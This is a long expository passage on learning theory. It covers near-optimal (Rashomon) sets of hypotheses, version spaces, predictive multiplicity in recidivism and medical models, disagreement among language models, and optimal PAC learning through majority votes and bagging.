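The penalised learner succeeds and is itself a near-minimiser. This does not contradict the result that every near-minimiser can fail, because the two results use different tolerances. With λ = √(8/m), the penalised learner's empirical risk may be up to λ/2, or about 1.4/√m, above the minimum. For 10,000 examples that is 0.014, whereas the tolerance in the failure result, c·m^(−3/2), is below 0.000001 because c is tiny. The good hypothesis is within the first tolerance but far outside the second. Nobody knows whether some learnable problem has only bad hypotheses within an intermediate tolerance such as 1/m.

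When a learner keeps the whole near-optimal set, the tolerance can determine whether the set contains any good hypotheses. If the tolerance is too small, every member fails, so drawing one at random fails too. Averaging members doesn't help, because the set is convex in these problems and any average is another member. Keeping all exact minimisers doesn't help either when there is only one.

At a tolerance of 1.4/√m or more, the set of near-optimal hypotheses always contains the penalised learner's hypothesis. A somewhat larger tolerance makes it likely to also contain the best hypothesis in the class, even though uniform convergence fails. The 1–3% tolerances common in practice are at least 1.4/√m once the sample size m exceeds 20,000, although they apply to classification accuracy, not to a convex loss.

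But the set can still have very bad members. In the clinic without the weak pull, the profile with a 1 on an unrecorded measurement has an empirical risk of exactly 0, so it belongs to the set at every tolerance, as does the all-zeros profile. Only a much larger sample removes such members. Carmon and colleagues' theorem also covers near-minimisers, and shows that with about 3d·ln(40/ε)/ε + 40/ε² examples, there is at least a 75% chance that every hypothesis within ε of the minimum has an excess risk of at most 40ε. Lowering that bound to 0.1 means setting ε to 0.0025, which takes about 11,600 examples per coordinate, plus 6.4 million. With fewer examples than coordinates, a learner that keeps the whole set still needs some way other than empirical risk to favour its good members.

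## What is guaranteed when every near-optimal hypothesis is kept?

A learner that returns only the empirical risk minimiser discards hypotheses that are barely distinguishable from it on the sample, and the best hypothesis in the class may be among them. Keeping every hypothesis whose empirical risk is within ε of the minimum retains the best one if ε is large enough, but it also retains weaker ones.

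### Two bounds

Suppose uniform convergence holds with deviation α, and let h* again be a hypothesis with risk L* and ĥ a minimiser. Then

L_S(h*) ≤ L* + α ≤ L(ĥ) + α ≤ L_S(ĥ) + 2α.

So with ε = 2α, the near-optimal set contains h*. For any member h of a set with tolerance ε,

L(h) ≤ L_S(h) + α ≤ L_S(ĥ) + ε + α ≤ L_S(h*) + ε + α ≤ L* + ε + 2α.

With ε = 2α, the set keeps the best rule, and every member has excess risk at most 4α, compared with 2α for ERM. For the 1,000 rectangles and 10,000 men, where α is 0.023, these bounds are 0.092 and 0.046.

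The worst case can occur. Suppose the best rectangle misclassifies 8% of men but, by chance, 10.3% of the sample, and that this is still the lowest sample error. Another rectangle that misclassifies 17.2% of men may, by chance, misclassify only 14.9% of the sample, which is just inside the tolerance.

Dey (2025), in *Valid Inference in Risk Minimization Problems*, proves both bounds and states that they hold together with probability at least 1 − 2δ. In fact 1 − δ is enough, since both follow from the same event. Dey also shows that a larger tolerance protects more than h*: the set contains every hypothesis with excess risk up to ε − 2α. (In convex problems without uniform convergence, the bound on the worst member fails.)

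### A confidence set for the best hypothesis

The first bound makes the near-optimal set a *confidence set* for h*, meaning that it is computed from the sample and contains h* with a stated probability, such as 95%. *Valid Inference for Machine Learning Model Parameters* (Dey and Williams, 2023) develops this view. Most earlier methods guaranteed this probability only in the limit of large samples or made stronger assumptions about the data.

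If 530 of 1,000 labels are yes, a classifier that always answers yes has a training error of 0.47, and one that always answers no has a training error of 0.53. Choosing between these two, ERM returns "always yes". Here α is 0.043, so the tolerance is 0.086. The errors differ by only 0.06, so the set keeps both classifiers. This means the sample doesn't settle which is better. With 10,000 labels in the same proportions, the tolerance falls to 0.027 and only "always yes" remains.

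This guarantee requires a sample size fixed in advance. *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (2024) uses *e-values* to build a different confidence set. An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose average is at most 1 if the claim under test is true, so it exceeds 20 at most 5% of the time. The set contains every hypothesis whose e-value is below 20. One version remains valid even if researchers look at the results before deciding whether to collect more data, but it requires a tuning parameter and a stronger condition on the data.

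### Eighteen guessers instead of one

In the earlier example, 1,000 classifiers guessed at random and the best one made 34 errors on 100 examples. A tolerance of 0.05 keeps the classifiers with at most 39 errors, about 18 in total. They are all useless, and the set is no more accurate than the best one alone.

But someone who has all 18 can tell that something is wrong without any new labels. Any two of them disagree on half of new inputs. The 18 typically split about 11 to 7, and 14 or more agree on only 3% of inputs. The error rates of two classifiers add up to at least their disagreement rate, so the average risk of any pair is at least 25%.

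That alone doesn't prove they are no better than chance. The 18 have an average training error of about 38%. If this were also their true error rate and they erred independently, two of them would disagree on about 47% of new inputs, and a majority vote of all 18 would be right about 85% of the time. A few hundred unlabelled inputs are enough to tell 47% from 50%. If the errors are not independent, the disagreement rate is harder to interpret, but it still shows something you couldn't see from the winner alone, that the sample doesn't determine how to classify new cases.

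### Choosing the tolerance

Now replace one guesser with the good classifier from before, whose risk is 0.4 and which ERM returned only 12% of the time. The table shows what different tolerances do on 100 examples:

| Tolerance (errors) | Chance that the set contains the good classifier | Guessers kept if the best makes 34 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 1 |
| 5 | 46% | 18 |
| 10 | 80% | 135 |
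| 15 | 96% | 460 |
| 46 | over 99% | 999 |

The 14% in the first row is higher than 12% because the set also keeps the good classifier when it ties for first place. The last row uses the guaranteed tolerance 2α, which is 0.46 for this small sample, and keeps the entire class. Dey notes that a set containing everything is a valid confidence set but has no statistical power.

More data solves the problem. With 10,000 examples, 2α is 0.046 and the limit on a member's excess risk is 0.092. A guesser's excess risk is 0.1, so with probability at least 95% only the good classifier remains.

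The tolerance 2α is also somewhat larger than necessary. The set loses h* only if h* has an empirical risk above its true risk, another hypothesis has one below its true risk, or both. The allowance for the first deviation covers only h*, so it does not need to grow with the number of hypotheses. With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, allowing 0.014 for the first deviation and 0.023 for the second gives a tolerance of 0.037 instead of 0.046.

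The class size drops out altogether if the comparison is with a reference model chosen before seeing the data, as in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018). To keep one particular good model with probability 1 − δ under 0–1 loss, it is then enough to widen the tolerance by

2√( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ),

or 0.024 in this case. If the cutoff is a fixed error rate instead of a reference model, a result in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* halves this to 0.012. Neither result limits how many bad hypotheses get in.

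The 1–3% tolerances common in practice do not come from such calculations. Even for a class of 1,000 hypotheses, getting 2α down to 0.02 takes about 53,000 examples. Another convention sets the tolerance as a percentage of the lowest risk. A 3% relative tolerance is 0.3 percentage points if the lowest error rate is 10%, and it admits only exact minimisers if the lowest rate is zero. *Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) mentions two reasons for choosing a particular relative tolerance: how much extra risk is acceptable in practice, and whether the data can distinguish the models statistically.

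The right tolerance also depends on what the set is for. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends making the set as large as permitted, because a larger set gives more choice to someone who also wants a simple or fair model. However, most of the added models make close to the maximum number of errors. Of the 18 guessers, about seven make exactly 39 errors, and the average member makes 3.7 of the five extra errors allowed. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) proves that, for small enough tolerances, the average member's accuracy converges to the best possible accuracy minus the full tolerance ε as the data grow.

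### From a set to a prediction

The user still needs a way to predict new cases from the set of hypotheses. One option is to pick a single member, perhaps the simplest. The 4α bound holds for all members at once, so it applies however the user chooses. Another option is to draw a member at random for each new case, which gives an error rate equal to the average risk of the members. A third is to take a majority vote.

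None of these is sure to recover the best hypothesis, even when the set contains it. Suppose the set consists of the classifier with risk 0.4 and 18 classifiers that guess at random. A random member errs 49.5% of the time. The good classifier decides a vote only when the other 18 split nine to nine, so the vote errs 48.1% of the time.

How much worse than its members can a vote be? For an example (x, y), let w(x, y) be the share of members that get it wrong. The average of w over the data distribution is the average risk of the members, which we can call r. The vote errs only where w is at least 1/2. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with average r reaches 1/2 with probability at most 2r, so

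L(vote) ≤ 2r.

The same proof works for weighted votes. In the rectangle example with L* = 0.08, the guaranteed upper bound on risk is 0.172 for any member and for a random draw, but it rises to 0.344 for the vote.

With three voters, the majority vote's error rate is at most 1.5 times the voters' average error rate. This limit can be reached. Suppose three separate groups of inputs each make up 10% of the population, a different pair of classifiers is wrong on each group, and all three classifiers are right on everything else. Each classifier then errs on 20% of the population, and the vote errs on 30%. With an odd number n of voters, the largest possible factor is 2n/(n + 1), which approaches 2 as n grows.

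Freund, Mansour and Schapire (2004) give a construction that reaches this limit in *Generalization Bounds for Averaged Classifiers*. All hypotheses are right on most of the population. On the remaining share, 2r, each is right slightly less than half the time, independently of the others. If that share is 10% and each of 100,000 hypotheses is right there with probability 0.49, each errs on about 5.1% of the population. But a small majority is wrong on nearly every input in that 10%, so the majority vote errs on almost 10% of the population.

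Freund and colleagues also describe the opposite case. One hypothesis has a risk of 1/8, and many others each have a risk of 1/4. With luck, ERM would find the hypothesis with risk 1/8. If the errors of the others are spread so evenly that three quarters of them are right on every input, the vote is almost never wrong. Whether voting helps therefore depends on whether many members are wrong on the same inputs, which their individual error rates don't determine.

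Their own method weights every hypothesis's vote by e^(−η·L_S(h)) instead of using a sharp cutoff. The positive number η sets how quickly the weight falls as the training error L_S(h) rises.

### Version spaces

The idea of keeping every acceptable hypothesis is older than the name Rashomon set. *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) describes a method that finds all the rules consistent with a set of positive and negative examples, and discusses its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. This set of consistent rules, called the *version space*, starts as the whole class, and each new example eliminates the rules that conflict with it.

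In the realisable case, this is the near-optimal set with ε = 0. The true rule makes no mistakes, so no correctly labelled example can eliminate it. The realisable bound covers every mistake-free hypothesis, so even the worst member of the set has the same guarantee as ERM, about 0.001 in the rectangle example.

A version space can often be stored as its boundaries instead of a list of its members. For rectangles, the most specific member is the tightest one around the medium-build men in the sample. The most general members cannot grow in any direction without including a man who is not of medium build. All members classify a man inside the tightest rectangle as medium build, and a man outside all of the most general ones as not medium build. Their classifications differ only for men in between.

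However, one wrong label can eliminate the true rule and may leave no rule at all. *Generalizing Version Spaces* (Hirsh, 1994) extends the method to inconsistent data by defining a set of acceptable rules for each piece of information and intersecting these sets.

*Polynomial-Time Learning with Version Spaces* also credits Haussler with showing in 1988 that the general boundary can grow exponentially with the data, even for simple "and" rules. Suppose there are 40 yes-or-no features, grouped into 20 pairs. One positive example has every feature, and each of 20 negative examples lacks a different pair and has the rest. To reject a negative example, a rule must require at least one of the two features that example lacks. The most general rules require exactly one feature from each pair, so there are 2^20, or about a million, of them after 21 examples.

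Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt (2004) show in *Version spaces and the consistency problem* that storing the boundaries is unnecessary. To find out whether all members answer yes on a new input, one can add that input to the sample with the label no and check whether any rule still fits. If none does, all members answer yes. Hirsh and colleagues prove that efficient reasoning with version spaces is possible if and only if there is an efficient way to check whether any rule fits a given sample.

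The same method works with a positive tolerance ε. The test is whether the lowest empirical risk among hypotheses that predict no on the new input is within ε of the overall minimum. This requires solving another ERM problem for each input, and it shows only whether any near-optimal hypothesis would vote no, not how many would.

### Computing and storing the set

An exact vote count generally requires the whole set. Freund and colleagues call their method "extremely inefficient" compared with standard alternatives, because it needs the training error of every rule in the class.

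For some classes, random sampling can at least estimate how large the set of near-optimal hypotheses is. Coupkova and Boutin (2024), in *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets*, draw hypotheses at random and count the share that are near-optimal. With 10,000 draws, the estimate is within 1.4 percentage points of the true share with 95% probability, if each draw's membership can be checked exactly. In one of their examples, linear classifiers separating two normally distributed groups in the plane, the share never falls below about 18%. But they also cite earlier work in which even the larger shares were around 10^(−39), and random draws would almost certainly find no member of a set that small.

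Decision trees, which classify by a sequence of yes-or-no questions, are one of the few classes for which researchers can list the entire set. This is still a large computation. With only 20 yes-or-no features there are about 8.4 × 10^18 trees of depth 4, and finding even one optimal tree is NP-hard. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, compare an exact method, SORTeD, with their approximate method, PRAXIS. These are some of the results for trees of depth up to 5, with a relative tolerance of 3% on training errors plus a penalty for each leaf:

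| Dataset | Examples | Features | Exact method | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 4,966 | 44 | 7 seconds, 0.16 GB | 0.1 seconds, 0.13 GB |
| Bank | 45,211 | 97 | 30 minutes, 1.2 GB | 2.4 seconds, 0.2 GB |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | 34 hours, 22 GB | 35 seconds, 0.28 GB |
| Higgs | 11 million | 84 | did not finish | 40 minutes, 22 GB |

PRAXIS tries each possible question in turn and uses a fast algorithm to complete the tree on both sides. It drops the question if the completed tree exceeds the tolerance, so it can miss trees when the fast algorithm fails to find a good completion. But on the datasets where Heile and colleagues could compare its output with the exact set, it found at least 98% of the trees on average.

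A large set of trees can be stored compactly because many of the trees share parts. If any of 1,000 left branches can go with any of 1,000 right branches, 2,000 stored branches represent a million trees. However, *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes sets of more than a million trees as impractical for real-world analysis.

The list also depends on how researchers prepare the data. Earlier methods needed yes-or-no features, so users had to split a measurement such as age at a few cutoffs. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *ArborEnum*, list trees over all possible cutoffs and find that coarse cutoffs can miss many near-optimal trees, important features and conflicts between predictions.

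An approach that takes less computation is to retrain a learner on many random resamples of the data and collect the resulting models. Two decision-tree studies cited by Heile and colleagues found that this missed many near-optimal trees, even when each run returned an optimal tree for its resample. The collected trees can therefore show that near-optimal models disagree, but not that they all agree.

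## How much do near-optimal models disagree in practice?

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described the *Rashomon effect*, the existence of many different models that fit the same data about equally well. The name comes from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. According to *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019), Breiman found the effect very common. He worried that when two equally accurate models rely on different features, we can't tell from either one which features matter. Such models can also give the same person different predictions, which Marx and colleagues call *predictive multiplicity*.

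Three numbers describe how large and how varied a near-optimal set is:

- The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of the hypothesis class that is near-optimal.
- *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose prediction at least one near-optimal model would change, compared with a baseline model (usually a minimiser).
- *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that a single switch from the baseline to another near-optimal model would change.

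In Marx and colleagues' earlier example, with 25 people at each corner of a square, the four best linear classifiers (here A to D) predict as follows:

| Corner | True label | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | − | − | − | − | + |
| (0, 1) | + | + | + | − | + |
| (1, 0) | + | + | − | + | + |
| (1, 1) | − | + | − | − | − |

With A as the baseline, switching to any of the others changes the predictions at two of the four corners, so the discrepancy is 50%. At every corner, at least one of the others predicts differently from A, so the ambiguity is 100%. A straight line can label the four corners in 14 ways (all 16 labellings except the correct one and its exact opposite), and four of these are optimal, so the ratio is 29%. Raising the tolerance from zero to 25 percentage points increases the ratio to 71% and the discrepancy to 75%.

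The ratio also depends on how we weight the hypotheses, a choice that Coupkova and Boutin call largely arbitrary. Suppose we draw the three coefficients of a linear classifier from a standard normal distribution instead of counting labellings. The ratio is then about 13% if the features are coded as 0 and 1 and about 18% if they are coded as −1 and 1, while ambiguity and discrepancy stay the same.

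### What a large set permits

Someone who has many near-optimal models can choose among them by a second criterion, such as simplicity or fairness, with little or no loss of measured accuracy. In *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) gave the first complete lists of near-optimal decision trees with few leaves. Their program, TreeFARMS, fixes some leaves of a tree, counts the errors those leaves make, and adds the fewest errors the rest of the tree could make. If the total exceeds the tolerance, it skips every tree that contains those leaves.

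On Monk2, a small benchmark dataset, TreeFARMS found about 100 million trees in 46 seconds with a relative tolerance of 10%. Methods that sample trees found between 488 and about 20,000 different trees, most of them not near-optimal. On COMPAS, a dataset about rearrests in the United States, a tolerance of 15% allows about 10^12 trees.

With a complete list of near-optimal trees, choosing one by another measure only requires sorting the list. In one of Xin and colleagues' examples, the tree that scored best on accuracy was a single leaf that gives everyone the same answer, while the tree that scored best on balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on positive and on negative cases, had six leaves. A list can also show which trees would have scored best on slightly different data. Whichever 1% of the examples is removed, the best tree for the rest always scores within 2 percentage points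 of the best score on the full data, so a list with that tolerance already contains it.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, by Semenova, Rudin and Parr, argues that a large set of near-optimal models probably contains a simple one. It also offers a test that is simple to run. If several standard algorithms all do about equally well, the set may be large and a search for a simple model worthwhile. The evidence came from 38 datasets, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. The fraction of the hypothesis space that is near-optimal was estimated by sampling decision trees of depth 7. Where this fraction was largest, five algorithms, from logistic regression to boosted trees, had training accuracies within about 5 points of each other. No dataset had both a large fraction and uneven performance across the algorithms.

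The theory offered for this pattern doesn't explain it well. If the simple models are spread through the class like N random draws and the ratio is R, the chance that all of them miss the near-optimal set is (1 − R)^N. With 100,000 simple models, a ratio of 0.0053% reduces that chance to 0.5%. But the ratios that counted as large in the experiments were around 10^(−39), and reaching 0.5% with those would take more than 10^39 simple models. Simple models must therefore lie much closer to good ones than random draws would. A second theorem assumes something like this, namely that every near-optimal model has a simple one that makes similar predictions.

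A tolerance of 5 percentage points is also large. If the best model errs 10% of the time, a simple model in the set may err 15% of the time, which is 50% more errors.

Fairness can also be the second criterion. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built new scoring rules for RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. On the training data, the false-positive rates of their ordinary rules differed by up to 30 percentage points between groups. They then searched among rules within one point of the best for those with the smallest differences in error rates. On people released later, the largest difference was 5 points, a modest improvement on the difference of about 6 points under the ordinary rules.

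### Decisions that depend on the choice of model

Some people's predictions depend on which near-optimal model is chosen. Marx and colleagues measured this ambiguity by checking, for each person, whether any linear classifier within the tolerance reverses the prediction. On eight datasets about reoffending and missed court dates, with a tolerance of one percentage point, the prediction could be reversed for between 4% and 53% of people.

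On the COMPAS rearrest data, switching from the baseline to any single near-optimal model changed at most 17% of predictions (the discrepancy), but 44% of people received a different prediction from at least one such model (the ambiguity). Based on the error rates alone, the discrepancy could have been as high as 66%. On new cases, the most discrepant classifier changed 15% of predictions and had an error of 34.5%, against 33.4% for the baseline.

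Near-optimal models can disagree more about some groups than others. In data on rearrests for violent crime, near-optimal classifiers gave conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people. Adding a second criterion does not always narrow the choice to one model. Marx and colleagues tried to choose among the classifiers for the rearrest data by minimising the difference in accuracy between African-Americans and others, but 102 classifiers were still within one percentage point of the best on both criteria.

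Ambiguity counts a person as affected even if the only classifier that reverses their prediction is one nobody would have deployed. Singh and Castillo came closer to measuring the typical effect of choosing one near-optimal model over another. They collected 78 scoring rules for RisCanvi with a tolerance of one percentage point and applied them to 1,881 people released in 2019. Two rules picked at random gave the same person the same prediction 91% of the time, although the rules' coefficients varied a lot. All 78 rules agreed on nearly 70% of people.

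If 78 models each err 35% of the time, roughly the rate for Singh and Castillo's ordinary rules, average agreement between pairs of models could be as low as 54%. When r of K models are wrong about a person, r(K − r) pairs disagree about that person, and total disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread evenly over people. The actual agreement was much higher because the rules mostly erred on the same people.

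Singh and Castillo present this as evidence that having many good models need not mean severe multiplicity. The 91% figure supports this view, but the 30% of people on whom the rules split is a minimum, since a complete search could find more rules and more conflicts. On COMPAS, a pool of logistic models missed most of the conflicts that the full search found. The 78 rules also had to have similar error rates across groups and risk scores that never fell when a risk factor got worse. Singh and Castillo note that these requirements may have reduced the disagreement.

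Their remedy is to give each person the lowest risk score that any of the 78 rules assigns, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Compared with the ordinary rules, this cut false positives from 43% to 28% but raised false negatives from 17% to 31%. Accuracy rose from 65% to 71%. Part of the gain arises because about 55% of people in the training data had reoffended, against 29% of those released in 2019, so the rules predicted reoffending too often. Taking the lowest score partly corrects this.

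Finding the exact set of near-optimal neural networks is generally intractable, as *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes, so researchers study pools of trained networks instead. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 networks for each of 20 combinations of medical dataset and architecture. The networks in each group of 50 differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The share of images on which they did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one architecture on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds.

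Lockfisch and colleagues call these networks equally valid because a statistical test could distinguish only two of the 1,000 from the best in their group. This does not show that the networks are equally good. In one group, accuracy varied by up to 16 percentage points, and there were too few images for the test to show that this was more than chance. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from networks that are worse, but validation accuracy predicted test accuracy too poorly to identify them.

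Lockfisch and colleagues also compared a smaller and a larger version of one architecture, again with 50 networks each:

| Images | Accuracy, smaller | Accuracy, larger | Change in share with unanimous predictions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 99.0% | 99.1% | −0.6 |
| Abdominal CT | 95.2% | 95.9% | −0.6 |
| OCT scans | 86.7% | 91.1% | +9.9 |
| X-rays | 83.0% | 82.8% | +0.1 |
| Breast ultrasound | 84.7% | 89.1% | +12.8 |

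Agreement between networks clearly improved only where accuracy did. This fits an approximate rule from earlier work: two networks trained from different random seeds disagree about as often as a single network errs, provided that the networks' collective confidence matches their accuracy. Their error rates would allow them to disagree up to twice that often. Agreement does not prove correctness, however, since all 50 networks made the same mistake on some images.

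In the RisCanvi data, the rules mostly disagreed about people close to the cutoff, where any single rule's answer is also fragile. Using one rule therefore hides the uncertainty without removing it. The people affected can't know that an equally accurate rule would have given them a better result. Marx and colleagues argue that they should be able to contest the prediction and have a say in which model is used. When a random seed changes a prediction, the harm also depends on what officials do with that prediction. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that research on multiplicity generally doesn't test whether differences between models affect human decisions.

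Some disagreements can be resolved with data. Suppose one model predicts an average reoffending risk of 30% for a group of people, another predicts 50%, and 48% of them reoffend. The first model's estimate is clearly too low, and raising it makes the model more accurate and brings it closer to the second. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, apply such corrections to pairs of models that disagree near a given case. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) reports that a related algorithm, Reconcile, quickly makes models almost identical in all their predictions.

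### Models that tie on test data and split elsewhere

The comparisons so far used cases like those the models learned from, but D'Amour and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when conditions change, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many distinct predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same distribution. Such predictors may behave very differently in use, and the paper gives examples from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, health records and genomics. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* stresses that behaviour can vary from one training run to the next even after developers have dealt with known causes of failure, such as poor training data.

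Low ambiguity on a test sample does not guarantee agreement under new conditions. If two features always have the same value in the training population, a classifier that uses the first and one that uses the second will make identical predictions. The discrepancy between them is zero, and no test on that population can distinguish them. If the features then differ for 20% of cases at a new hospital, the classifiers will disagree on exactly those cases.

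Forecasts can diverge even without such a change. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) compared near-optimal time-series models and found that their forecasts from some starting points differed enormously.

### Language models

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared language models' answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Models with similar accuracy gave different answers to between 16% and 66% of the questions. Among models that got more than 60% right, the range was 16% to 38%, though more accurate models have less room to disagree. These models are not a near-optimal set in the strict sense, since different developers trained them on different data.

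The differences matter when researchers use language models to label data. Yang and Wang reanalysed a trial of a literacy programme in which human raters had scored pupils' essays. The human scores gave an estimated effect of 0.44. When eight language models scored the same essays, the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. In a second study, on Russian state television, labels from some models reproduced the original finding, while labels from others supported the opposite conclusion.

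In one simulation, two annotators with similar accuracy led to very different estimates of a drug's effect on a side effect. The true effect was 1.0, and three simulated annotators recorded which patients had the side effect. Two were about 94% accurate, but one tended to miss the side effect in treated patients, which gave an estimate of 0.37, and the other tended to miss it in untreated patients, which gave 1.43. The third was 85% accurate and erred at random, which gave an estimate of 0.62, closer to the true effect than either of the others.

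Models trained with a single developer's recipe can differ too. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, trained language models that differed only in their random seed and measured how far apart their next-word probabilities were. Early in training the models became more alike, then they diverged sharply. The larger models later converged again slowly, with faster convergence at larger sizes, but the smaller ones never did. The models agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones.

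Even a single language model can be similarly arbitrary. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) studies how a fixed model's decisions change with the order of the options or with a rewording that keeps the meaning.

### Does a large set imply good generalisation?

In Semenova, Rudin and Parr's experiments, every dataset with a large Rashomon ratio also had test accuracy within about 5 points of training accuracy. In their 2019 study, as they moved to richer model classes, such as deeper trees, training error first fell while the ratio held steady or grew, then levelled off while the ratio fell. This happened on all 52 datasets, and the class at the turning point was often a good choice for prediction.

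Coupkova and Boutin prove a related guarantee for a learner that draws a few hypotheses at random and keeps the one with the lowest training error. If 18% of linear classifiers in the plane are near-optimal, 27 random draws include at least one of them with probability 99.5%. The learner then needs uniform convergence over only those 27 hypotheses. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this gives α ≈ 0.019, compared with about 0.057 from the VC bound for all linear classifiers. A large ratio therefore helps a learner that restricts itself to a few random hypotheses, but it doesn't show that an empirical risk minimiser over the whole class will do well.

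The earlier class of 999 guessers and one classifier with risk 0.4 is a counterexample. With 100 examples and a tolerance of 0.05, about 2% of the class is typically near-optimal, a far larger ratio than 10^(−39). Yet ERM usually returns a guesser, whose true error is far above its training error.

Label noise can also make the set larger. If each label is flipped with probability ρ, a classifier's risk changes from L to ρ + (1 − 2ρ)L, so all differences in risk shrink by the factor 1 − 2ρ. With ρ = 0.2, a classifier that was 8 points worse than the best is only 4.8 points worse, which brings it within a 5-point tolerance. At ρ = 0.5 the labels carry no information, so every classifier has a risk of 0.5 and the ratio, measured by true risk, is 100%. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* found large ratios in both clean and noisy datasets, so noise isn't the only cause.

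Good generalisation does not require a large ratio either. Two of the 38 datasets, one on forged banknotes and the other on distinguishing handwritten fours from nines, had ratios of about 10^(−42) or less, yet the algorithms were highly accurate on new cases. On other datasets with ratios just as small, the algorithms differed widely or failed to generalise. Semenova, Rudin and Parr point to the amount of data and the quality of the features as other causes of good generalisation.

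## Does a vote among several minimisers beat one minimiser?

Classifiers that err on different inputs can correct one another in a vote. In the realisable case, this gives a better worst-case guarantee than ERM can. With d again standing for the VC dimension, some ERMs have a risk of order

d·ln(m/d) / m,

whereas the best learners achieve order d/m, which no learner can improve on in general. (Both rates also include a term of order ln(1/δ)/m for the chance of failure.) For d = 10 and m = 10,000, the two orders are 0.0069 and 0.001.

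### Where the logarithm comes from

Suppose there are 1,001 towns, and each rule in the class labels exactly one town yes and the rest no. The examples come evenly from the 1,000 towns that the true rule labels no, so every label in the sample is no.

A proper learner has to pick a town to label yes, and the only choice that causes no errors is the town that never comes up. After 5,000 examples, about seven of the other 1,000 towns are still unseen, and nothing in the sample distinguishes them from the right one. If the right town was chosen at random, any proper learner picks a wrong one about 85% of the time, and a wrong pick has a risk of 0.001. Ruling out all 1,000 towns takes about 7,500 examples on average. The last unseen town alone takes 1,000 of these, since each draw has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting it. The logarithm comes from this total, which is about 1,000 × ln(1,000)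 plus a small correction.

A learner that labels every town "no" never makes a mistake, but its rule is outside the class. This is a milder form of the earlier problem with rules that name exactly half of the towns, where proper learners failed altogether. With two labels, proper learners lose at most a logarithmic factor, but they can't always avoid that loss. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, prove that for every d there is a class on which any proper learner needs on the order of (d·ln(1/r) + ln(1/δ))/r examples to reach risk r.

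They also show which classes have this problem. The *hollow star number* is the largest k for which k points can be labelled so that no hypothesis fits, but changing any single label makes some hypothesis fit. It is 1,001 for the towns, because no rule labels every town "no". If the number is infinite, the logarithmic factor applies to every proper learner. If it is finite, then under fairly general conditions some proper learner avoids that factor.

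For linear rules in n dimensions, the hollow star number is only n + 2, and the rule with the largest margin achieves the optimal rate. With nine dimensions (so d = 10), 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, Bousquet and colleagues' bound on this rule's risk is 0.0034. For rectangles, the tightest rectangle around the positive examples also achieves the optimal rate. A vote can therefore improve the rate only for some classes, and only over some ways of choosing a minimiser.

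### From thousands of voters to three

In the town example, suppose we split the 5,000 examples into three equal parts, and each part's minimiser picks one town at random from those it hasn't seen and labels it yes. Each part misses about 190 towns, so all three minimisers are almost certainly wrong. But two of them pick the same town only about 0.3% of the time. The rest of the time, the majority vote labels every town no, which is the perfect rule that no proper learner could return.

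The vote does better than a single minimiser even when the minimisers don't choose at random. If each picks the alphabetically first unseen town, agreement is much more likely, but the vote is still wrong about one town only 28% of the time, compared with 85% for a single minimiser with all 5,000 examples.

Hans Simon showed in 2015 that votes of this kind nearly remove the logarithm in general. Hanneke (2015) removed it completely in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, settling a question that had been open for decades. Hanneke's learner divides the sample into four blocks and forms three groups of voters. Each group trains on a different pair of the last three blocks, together with parts of the first block, which the learner divides again in the same way. When fewer than four examples are left to divide, the learner fits a minimiser to each resulting subsample and takes a majority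 vote.

Each of the last three blocks is missing from one group and present in the other two. Suppose the first group's majority is wrong on some set of inputs. The block that group wasn't trained on is fresh data, so if the set is large, many of the block's examples fall inside it. The voters in the other two groups were trained on those examples and are right on all of them, so they are seldom wrong elsewhere in the set. The overall vote can fail on an input only if at least one group's majority is wrong and at least a quarter of the voters in the other groups are also wrong.

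The number of subsamples grows like m^0.79, reaching 2,187 for 10,000 examples. *Bagging*, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, is much simpler. It draws examples at random from the sample, with replacement, to form *bootstrap samples*, fits a minimiser to each, and takes a vote. Larsen (2022) proved in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* that bagging achieves the same optimal rate with 18·ln(2m/δ) bootstrap samples, or 233 for 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05. Each bootstrap sample may be as small as 2% of the full sample.

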